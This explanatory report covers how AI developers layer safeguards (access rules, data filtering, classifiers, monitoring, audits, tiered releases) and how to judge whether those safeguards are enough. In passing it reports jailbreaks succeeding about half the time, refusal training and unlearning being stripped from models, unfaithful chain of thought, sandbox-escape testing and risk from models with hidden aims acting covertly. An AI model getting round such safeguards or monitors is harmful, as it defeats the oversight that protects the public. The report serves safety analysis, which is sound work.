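# AI developers' safety measures: how the layers combine and how to judge whether they are enough

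## What a safety stack is and how developers came to use one

A safety stack is the set of measures that an AI developer uses together to keep a model from causing harm. The general-purpose models discussed here write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model that can tutor a virology student can probably also help someone who wants to grow a virus. Developers have found no single measure that reliably separates the two uses, so they use several at once.

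The measures fall into four parts. Restrictions govern who may use the model and for what. Data practice means choosing and cleaning the material the model learns from. Model practice covers training the model to behave well and monitoring it in use. In external auditing, an independent party uses non-public information to check the developer's claims and practices. A layer is any single measure that can stop harm by itself, such as a filter or an access rule.

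### One request and the places to stop it

Suppose someone asks a chat model for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the servers of its provider (the company or group that developed it and makes it available) and users reach it over the internet.

The request first goes through the account system. The provider's usage rules forbid it, but rules alone don't stop a determined user. The provider can also ask for proof of identity, limit the riskiest abilities to vetted customers, and ban people who have broken the rules before. The request then goes to a classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless and can block the request before it reaches the main model.

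If the classifier misses a harmful request, the model's response depends on how the provider trained it months earlier. The provider may have removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data, so the model can give little help, or it may have left them in and trained the model to refuse. While the model works, monitors can check its internal signals or its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that many models write before answering). A second classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. Afterwards, the provider's staff can search the logs for patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation.

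That makes seven places to stop one request. The account system belongs to restrictions, the missing knowledge to data practice, and the other five to model practice, though developers usually act on a finding in the logs by closing an account, which is a restriction. All seven let some harmful requests through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists a weakness for nearly every technique it surveys. Curators make errors when they clean very large datasets, content filters need extra computing power and fail against some attacks, and a model's written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to what it is doing.

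External auditors can check whether the seven places on this path work as the provider claims. They are not on the path themselves and cannot block a request, but a bad finding may hold back a release. Audits differ a good deal in how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

Some obstacles to misuse come from outside the provider and aren't part of its stack. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These controls affect how much harm follows when the stack fails.

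### Misuse, unintended behaviour and theft

The pathogen request is an example of misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. Developers also have to guard against two other dangers, and a stack that works well against misuse may do little against either.

Unintended behaviour is harm done by the model's own actions, which nobody asked for. An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) might delete files or break into a system while doing an innocent task. Vetting customers and classifying their requests do not help, because the customer means no harm and the request is harmless. The layers that help are training, monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning, human approval of risky steps, and sandboxing, which limits what the agent can reach. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes how its reliance on such layers changes over time. During training,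 when it knows least about how the model will behave, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once people outside the research team use the model, the model's trained dispositions and system-level controls matter more. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain a highly capable model. It now considers it responsible to train its frontier models with no live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes.

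Theft means copying the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers. The thief then runs the model on other machines, with no account system, classifiers or logs. The stolen model keeps its refusal training, but a thief with some technical skill can train it away. Of the measures on the request's path, only data cleaning keeps much of its effect. The main defence therefore has to be information security that prevents the theft, which fits best under restrictions because it limits who can reach the model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is weak reassurance, because they also report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

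Developers distinguish these dangers by writing threat models, which describe who or what could cause a particular harm and by what steps. How useful a safety layer is depends on the threat model.

### What a download takes away

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. By releasing the weights, the provider loses the safety layers that run on its servers, just as it would if the weights were stolen, because prompts and outputs no longer have to pass through those servers.

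| Place to stop the request | Part of the stack | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and usage rules | Restrictions | Licence terms remain, with no account to close |
| Classifier on the request | Model practice | Only if the person running the model adds one |
| Missing knowledge | Data practice | Remains, unless someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Refusal | Model practice | Remains until someone trains it away |
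| Monitors during the answer | Model practice | Only if the person running the model adds them |
| Classifier on the answer | Model practice | Only if the person running the model adds one |
| Review of logs | Model practice | The provider has no logs |

Only two of the seven survive to any real extent, and one is sturdier than the other. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second key update to the previous *International AI Safety Report*, looked at "unlearning", a family of methods that suppress harmful knowledge in a model that already has it. Researchers have undone it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Leaving the knowledge out of the training data from the start holds up better. The 2026 report describes this as ten times more robust than defences added after training, but warns that filtering the data may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

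The provider also cannot reverse the release. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies persist, and nobody can force people who have them to install a fix.

Open release can still be worthwhile. It lets poorer institutions build on models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. It also helps one part of the stack, because many more outsiders can examine the model, although the developer can't recall it if they find a problem. How much the missing layers matter depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If that lag holds, an ability that seven layers guard in a closed model today could appear within about a year in an open-weight model with only two.

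### From joint advice to published policies

Providers of hosted models learned early that they could not predict the dangers by reasoning alone. In March 2022, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that people often misused its service in different ways from those it had feared most. In June 2022, it joined Cohere and AI21 Labs, two other language model developers, in publishing *Best practices for deploying language models*.

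That short text already covers most of the modern stack. The three companies asked providers to publish usage rules and enforce them with rate limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring for unusual activity. They also asked providers to reduce bias in the training data, evaluate models thoroughly, and train them on human feedback to reduce unsafe behaviour. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft added statements of support. The text does not include independent audits or protection of the weights against theft.

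In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing by outside experts before release and security for unreleased model weights. However, Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

In the same year, METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a more detailed kind of promise called a frontier safety policy. In this document, a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards if its models reach a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that the developer has specified. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and by November 2026 METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish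 such documents, and four more joined later.

Twelve of those twenty had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Of the other eight, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind, and 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework. The count still appears to be twelve in mid-2026, at least among the best-known developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, credits five with frameworks, all among those twelve, and urges the other four (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish one.

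METR compared the twelve policies and picked out nine common elements.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the weights against unauthorised access | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
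| Halting development | Conditions for stopping work on a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight of the policy, inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the policy will change over time | 12 |

The counts record only whether an element is present, which is a low bar. A threshold, for example, works only if the developer's tests bring out everything the model can do, and xAI and Magic have thresholds without a commitment to that kind of testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a stricter standard to twelve published frameworks. The median framework scores about 18%, and a company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would score 54%. The study's main criticism is that the frameworks are often too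 vague for outsiders to tell what a company will do, or later whether it did it.

The two rows on halting are also out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

Parts of the voluntary system have become law. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and large developers there must now write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York enacted its RAISE Act that December and then amended it to closely match California's law, according to *The new frontier* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to METR (2026), companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice were expected to follow it from August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later; a company that declines to sign, as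 Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The think tank CSIS compared these rules with the Seoul commitments in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that nearly all of them require protection of model weights, a measure absent in 2022.

Companies are still making new voluntary pledges. In September 2026, six companies signed a document with President Trump agreeing to bring in external auditors and set up independent oversight committees, according to the news agency Report in *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA criticized the call for lacking enforcement power.

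### Defence in depth

The principle behind all these lists is defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues describe it in the 2026 report as layering several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the next may still stop the harm. They compare this to protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some infections through but together cut the risk substantially. They also draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, with the holes in one slice in front of solid parts of the next.

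How well the layers protect depends largely on whether they are independent. If several slices share the same weakness, their holes line up, and the number of layers is a poor guide to how much protection they give.

The report cautions that although developers have made their models harder to attack, "attackers still succeed at a high rate". According to the 2025 update, sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. That figure comes from tests that developers reported on individual models shortly after release, using inputs written to get around the safeguards. It does not measure how often someone defeats account checks, classifiers and log review together and then goes on to cause harm. The rate for a full stack against a real criminal could be far lower, but these tests can't establish it, and an attacker who needs only one success can usually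 make more than ten attempts.

A provider can have every layer in this section and still not know whether they are enough. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains, and someone has to decide whether it is small enough. At present, that is mostly the developer. OpenAI writes that it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access, and that its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may review the result. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such a decision before a model is released. What evidence would show someone who does not already trust the developer that the layers are enough?

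## Deciding what the precautions must achieve

Evidence can show that the layers are enough only after someone has decided what they must achieve. A filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests may be more than enough for a weak model but far too little for a strong one. To set the requirement, a developer has to write down the threat, estimate how much the model adds to it, choose how much risk to tolerate, and then work out what the layers must achieve. The last step is simple arithmetic, and most of the difficulty is in estimating how much the model adds to the threat.

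### Writing the threat model

A threat model is useful if it is specific enough to test. "Biological risk" is too vague. A better version describes a person with an undergraduate science degree, no laboratory experience and a small budget who wants to make and release a known pathogen. That person must obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Testers can then ask how much the model would help at each step, and safeguard designers can ask what would prevent that help.

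In the twelve policies that METR compared, the most common threat models are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which models speed up AI development. Some policies are more detailed than others. Meta's lists scenarios, such as one in which small groups with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols, while Amazon's refers more generally to a model guiding malicious actors.

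The choice of attacker can change a risk assessment, because a threat model that covers only novices would miss any risk from experts. Anthropic judged that its Sonnet 5 model gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make chemical or biological weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

Unintended behaviour needs a different kind of threat model, because there is no attacker whose attempts can be counted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes specific pathways through which a model with unintended aims could cause harm, and argues for eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Another is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which is probably the hardest claim to support because developers can't test pathways that no one has thought of.

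### How much the model adds

An attacker without AI still has search engines, textbooks and videos, so the bar depends on uplift, the difference the model makes to the attacker's chance of success. The size of the uplift depends on what the model is compared with. For their biological thresholds, OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. A developer could also compare its model with what rivals have already released, which makes the uplift look smaller and raises problems discussed in a later section.

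The largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

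The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), against 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Nine successes in total are too few to tell whether AI helps. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

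Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

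Neither ratio can go directly into a threat model. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at, so more practised users might have got more help from the models. The models are also well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The study is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into virologists, but it only weakly supports any more precise conclusion.

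### From a tolerable risk to a required block rate

The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose ten people a year seriously attempt a biological attack. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 0.3% chance with a model that has no safeguards. The developer decides to tolerate one extra successful attack per 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year.

Let N be the number of attempts per year, p₀ the chance of success without AI, p₁ the chance with it, and b the share of attempts in which the safeguards deny the attacker any useful help. Then:

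extra attacks per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − b)

With no safeguards, b is zero and the model adds 10 × 0.2% = 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. To stay under the limit L, the safeguards must reach:

b ≥ 1 − L ÷ (N × (p₁ − p₀)) = 1 − 0.001 ÷ 0.02 = 95%

The attacks that would happen without AI (here one per century) will happen whatever the developer does. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the answer.

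| Assumption | Chance of success with AI | Extra attacks a year, no safeguards | Share of attempts to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3% | 0.02 | 95% |
| AI multiplies success by 0.74 | 0.074% | None | None |
| AI multiplies success by 1.42 | 0.142% | 0.0042 | 76% |
| AI multiplies success by 2.62 | 0.262% | 0.0162 | 94% |
| AI multiplies success by 10 | 1% | 0.09 | 98.9% |
| 100 attempts a year | 0.3% | 0.2 | 99.5% |
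| Limit of one extra attack in 5,000 years | 0.3% | 0.02 | 99% |

The multiplier 1.42 is the pooled estimate of Hong and colleagues, and 0.74 and 2.62 are the ends of its interval. The best trial of its kind is therefore compatible both with needing no safeguards and with having to block 94% of attempts. The true multiplier could also be higher. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five independent steps, the overall chance would rise almost sixfold. The trial provides little evidence of such compounding, since its model estimates a multiplier of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, but that estimate is uncertain too.

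The number of attempts is also hard to estimate. Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report on misuse, including biological misuse, that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park*, counts five biological cases in the report, and in one of them Anthropic judged that the model's help had been mainly clerical. The five cases cannot simply be used as N, because they are only the ones that one provider caught, and at least two involved research planned at institutions rather than by a lone novice, as in the example.

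An "attempt" in this calculation means a person's whole project, not a single request. If a filter stops 95% of requests and an attacker gets ten independent tries, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets through. Traffic that never passes through the filter also counts as unblocked, so a developer that measures its filter only on the traffic that reaches it will overestimate b. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic revised its February risk verdict after finding that traffic had gone unfiltered for 11 months.

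### Numerical limits

The tolerated rate in the example is a numerical risk limit, which older industries have used for decades. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The last row of the table uses that figure. An engineered pathogen could kill far more than 50 people, so there is a case for a stricter limit.

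A numerical limit lets a developer derive a target for its safeguards before release, and lets outsiders check the calculation. But the limit is only as useful as the estimates compared with it. Chemical plant engineers can base their estimates on failure records for valves and pumps, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics. A developer that wanted to release its model could choose individually defensible values for N and p₁ that put the estimated risk under almost any limit. It is also unclear who should choose the limit, because most of the people who bear the risk are not the developer's customers and have no say.

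Developers mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic (2026) says that, with safeguards in place, the catastrophic risk from its Fable 5.1 model helping to make known chemical or biological weapons is "low but not negligible". In August 2026 it raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

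Outsiders can still challenge a risk verdict given in words rather than numbers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. With access to some non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It could criticise the rigour of the argument, but it had no stated figure to test the conclusion against. Rough numbers with wide ranges seem better than a verdict in words, provided that the developer publishes the ranges and does not rely on the favourable end to justify releasing a model.

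### Gross disproportion and reasonable care

Once a developer has met a limit, the limit gives it no reason to improve further. British safety law addresses this by requiring employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a rule usually known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The classic case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), brought after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The Court of Appeal held that the employer had to weigh the risk against the cost of averting it, and could omit a precaution only if it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. In practice, regulators combine the rule with an upper limit on risk, above which cost does not ordinarily excuse an employer from reducing it.

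In the worked example, blocking 95% of attempts leaves 0.001 extra attacks a year. If an attack would do £10 billion of damage, the remaining risk costs society an average of £10 million a year. Suppose a further safeguard would halve that risk, saving £5 million a year, but would cost £20 million a year, partly because it would also block legitimate biologists. The safeguard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but if "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the gain (the law has no fixed ratio), ALARP would still require it, because its cost is only four times the gain.

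This suits a field where safeguards are improving, because developers must adopt each new one once it becomes affordable. However, it depends just as much on uncertain estimates, and it needs a regulator with the skill and access to challenge a company's calculations. British inspectors also rely heavily on established good practice, such as recognised engineering standards, but AI developers have little of that yet.

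Reasonable care is the standard of negligence law. A person harmed by a company can claim damages if the company took less care than a reasonable one would have. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This formula does not require the £20 million safeguard, which would prevent only £5 million of expected harm. Courts often apply the standard more loosely, but unlike ALARP, it is not weighted towards safety.

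The advantage of a reasonable-care standard is that legislators don't have to predict which safeguards will work. A company also can't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors do no more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for lost cargo because the boats lacked working radios that could have received storm warnings, even though most tugs had none. The drawback is that the court decides after the harm. A developer can't know beforehand that it has met the standard, victims have to show that its carelessness contributed to their loss, and no company could pay for a pandemic. California's legislature tried to use the standard preventively in SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

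### Capability thresholds

Developers have chosen to use capability thresholds, which avoid most of these estimates. OpenAI's framework has two, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs, before it is released, safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development.

A developer can use a threshold without counting attackers or putting a price on an attack, and can test whether a model crosses it before anyone outside the company has access. A threshold also allows for caution when the evidence is unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. Waiting for proof of such help might have taken years, given how little the laboratory trial could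 settle.

However, a threshold only sets when a developer steps up its safeguards, not whether they reduce the risk enough. In terms of the formula, it sets a value of b without checking it against L. Much also depends on words like "significantly" and "meaningful", which two careful testers can read differently. The version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on assessing risk as a whole, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview.

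### Opus 5.5 between two levels

Anthropic's policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, another online summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 decision is a cautious assumption. Anthropic's summary of the system card describes the model as broadly as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively" placed at CB-1, and its entry for Fable 5.1 says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold. For CB-2, Anthropic relied on red-teaming by experts, who looked for the model's limits and found that it struggled to produce original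 ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model cannot substitute for scarce human experts.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1, so the model gets ASL-3 protections, a package of deployment and security measures that includes real-time classifiers to block help with weapons. Anthropic also restricts the model's use for "dual-use" biology, meaning research that could serve good or harmful ends, as it had done for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It did not apply this broader restriction to Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, which it also treats as CB-1, or to Opus 5, which it had placed at CB-1 rather than CB-2 two months earlier.

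So models between the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds do not all have the same safeguards. This is sensible, because ability rises gradually and a model just below CB-2 is more dangerous than one just above CB-1. But outsiders can no longer tell from a model's level what protection to expect, because Anthropic decides whether to add the broader restriction by judging how close the model is to CB-2.

The upper level, CB-2, has moved too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that CB-2 used to concern help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3 of the policy, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face, a model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing its best scientists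 could meet the old threshold but not the new one. Such a case is plausible, since in June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 while saying that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### Acceptance criteria and safety margins in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tries to connect the threshold to a decision about the remaining risk. Providers that sign it must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must define tiers for each serious risk they identify. According to the text quoted in METR's comparison, the tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and can also draw on estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so the provider always has a higher tier to watch for. A provider may use other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk, except for the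 four risks that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The provider must then explain why meeting its criteria makes each risk, and all the risks together, acceptable. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it determines that they are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, or take a step such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

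It must also leave a safety margin for three kinds of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance when someone connects it to better tools. The tests may have underestimated what it can do. Attackers may find ways around the safeguards. In the worked example, a provider that used the central estimate of uplift, 1.42, would aim to block 76% of attempts. Using the upper end of the interval, to allow for an underestimate, raises the target to 94%. Allowing for later jailbreaks or better tools would raise it further.

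The Code does not specify how large the margin must be or what level of risk is acceptable. Two providers could assess equally capable models, choose different margins and reach opposite decisions about release. Each could argue to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, that it had followed the Code.

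## Restricting who may use the model and for what

A provider that can't show its model is safe enough for everyone can still release it to some people, or for some purposes. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

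That split is one of several restrictions that a user of Astra meets, and the first is the usage policy.

### Usage policy, region and age

A usage policy stops only people who are willing to follow rules, but it gives the provider grounds for closing the accounts of people who break it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's policies prohibit malicious activity in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI may also act against dual-use work if it sees signs of bad intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm. This is hard on people whose honest work looks suspicious, such as a researcher who spends weeks looking for flaws in her employer's software, because they can't know in advance what OpenAI will count as escalation. A provider can respond to a violation only if another layer detects it, so it can't tell from the policy alone whether the policy is working.

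Region limits keep out casual users and ordinary companies in the excluded countries. OpenAI says it is taking extra steps to restrict access to Astra in high-risk jurisdictions and by high-risk entities. A state intelligence service can work through people and companies abroad, so these limits are probably least effective against the attackers that governments worry about most. They also shut out honest users, such as a hospital in an excluded country that wants to secure its network. Investigators usually discover failures late, when they trace misuse to a group that should have had no access.

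OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. Astra's training for these users covers areas such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, and teaches it not to engage in romantic role-play with them. Parents also get some controls. Because OpenAI partly relies on prediction, some adults will get the restricted version and some teenagers the adult one. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for minors, but OpenAI ran those tests with the protections for minors already switched on, so the scores don't show how often it correctly identifies a teenager.

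### Identity checks and rate limits

Individuals who want more of Astra's cyber abilities must verify their identity, and organisations can apply on behalf of their teams. An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name and gives investigators a starting point. But it excludes people without the right documents and those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a dissident who suspects there is spyware on her phone.

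An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys (codes that let a customer's software use an AI model) from their victims' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. An identity check on the key's rightful owner would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by requiring individuals in its programme for vetted defenders to turn on stronger account security. Those who don't turn it on get only standard access.

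Rate limits cap how much an account can do in a given time. They slow down anyone who tries request after request until one gets through, and they make large-scale abuse more expensive. But honest businesses also send a lot of traffic. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers' requests peaked at several per second. A cap low enough to hamper them would also hamper a company that runs many coding agents at once.

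Heavy use is also a poor sign of danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that the highest-risk users were not always the most prolific. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across several sessions and accounts. A limit on each account would not stop them, and no one would notice without connecting the accounts.

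### The staged release of Astra

In a staged release, a provider gives the model to a few users first and widens access as it learns how they use it. OpenAI started with its own staff, restricting Astra's deployment for an initial period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. On 3 September 2026 it released the model, with the full production safeguards, to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Fortune (2026).

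A smaller group of "alpha testers" could use the model's full cyber abilities. A separate Fortune article (2026) reports that this group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

A staged release limits the damage from problems that testing missed, because the provider can watch a few known customers closely and halt the release before millions of people have the model. A stage of a few days is probably long enough to reveal a safeguard that blocks too much ordinary work, but a patient attacker may do nothing noticeable in that time. OpenAI told Fortune that it also wanted the limited start to give it time to add computing capacity for a very large model.

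The delay annoyed customers, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI had also warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A staged release has failed if a serious problem becomes known only after the last stage, when the provider would have to take the model away from people who already depend on it.

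### Separate versions for vetted users

Providers offer separate tiers because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. To persuade a software maker to fix a flaw, a security team may have to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows the flaw can be used. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had found that leading models often refused their requests. The standard version of Astra reviews code and patches flaws, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it won't write these exploits.

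The access tier made a large difference in OpenAI's own tests. Standard Astra completed 2.4% of the proof-of-concept tasks, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the tier for vetted defenders. For cyber red-teaming, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

Within the tier, then, refusal has almost disappeared as a layer of protection for this kind of work. In the previous section's formula, b (the share of attempts that the safeguards defeat) falls sharply for Blue users, so the vetting has to compensate by keeping N (the number of attempts) very low among them. OpenAI still monitors vetted users and blocks the most dangerous requests. Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

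When OpenAI introduced its most permissive tier, Daybreak Red, in August 2026, it offered a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. This model responded to 95% of advanced requests in what appears to be the same test, but had reached only "High" rather than "Critical". Vetted users therefore get either the stronger model with tighter limits or the weaker one with looser limits, which seems a sensible way to trade one risk against another.

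Anthropic has made a similar split but gives the two versions different names. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain US organisations could use Mythos when it was released in September.

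| Version | Who could use it in September 2026 | Treatment of risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, standard | Daybreak organisations, then paying users and API customers | Patches flaws, refuses advanced cyber work |
| Astra, Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders, after the first testers | Writes most proof-of-concept exploits, refuses most advanced requests |
| Astra, full cyber abilities | A small group of testers | Allows advanced cyber work |
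| Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity |
| Mythos 5.1 | Certain US organisations | Allows more in approved cyber and life-science work |

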